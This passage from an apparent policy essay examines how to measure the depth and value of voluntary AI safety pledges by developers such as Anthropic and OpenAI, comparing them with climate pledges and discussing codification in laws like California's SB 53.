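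Rapid change makes AI safety pledges harder to measure than climate pledges. Governments renew NDCs every five years, whereas Anthropic released five versions of its policy in under five months. The duties in a pledge can also become outdated. Promising to test the final version of a model was reasonable while the main danger was misuse after release. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company could keep this pledge, and test as much as it did when it signed, while the pledge covered less and less of the risk.

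Finally, there are few developers to compare. Almer and Winkler could test their method on 19 places without Kyoto limits. The six companies that signed the accord include all the leading American developers, so an analyst would have to compare the signatories with smaller firms or with Chinese ones that face different laws and pressures. The companies also copy each other. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Altman matched the promise on evaluators at once. If a pledge leads rival companies to raise their standards, it will look shallower when measured against industry practice.

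Because so few companies have signed AI safety pledges, an analyst can study each one closely instead of relying on averages. A short written record of what each company was doing on the signing date about each duty in its pledge would be more useful than a model.

### Can a pledge that changes nothing still help?

Defenders of shallow pledges reply that a promise to continue a current practice can stop a company from abandoning that practice. Suppose a developer already gives testers three weeks and promises to keep doing so. The pledge's measured depth is zero, but if there were a 40% chance that competition would otherwise reduce testing to one week, and the promise halved that chance, the pledge would be worth 0.4 weeks of testing on average. As with climate laws, the value depends on whether the pledge actually constrains the company.

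Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but critics could point to the retreat because the promise was in writing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any developer's promises. The damage to Anthropic's reputation may make the next company hesitate to drop a promise, or to make one. Altman's statement gave critics a similar standard for judging OpenAI's programme, and OpenAI responded that it would deepen the access over time.

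A company can quickly rewrite its own policy, so a pledge holds better when someone else controls the text. The signatories of the White House accord acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Under California's SB 53, a large developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and justify the change. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported that law along with similar bills in New York and Illinois, and Amodei's outline for federal legislation includes embedded evaluators. A law requiring embedded evaluators would add little to what Anthropic does now with METR, but it would prevent the company from dropping the practice and require its rivals to adopt it.
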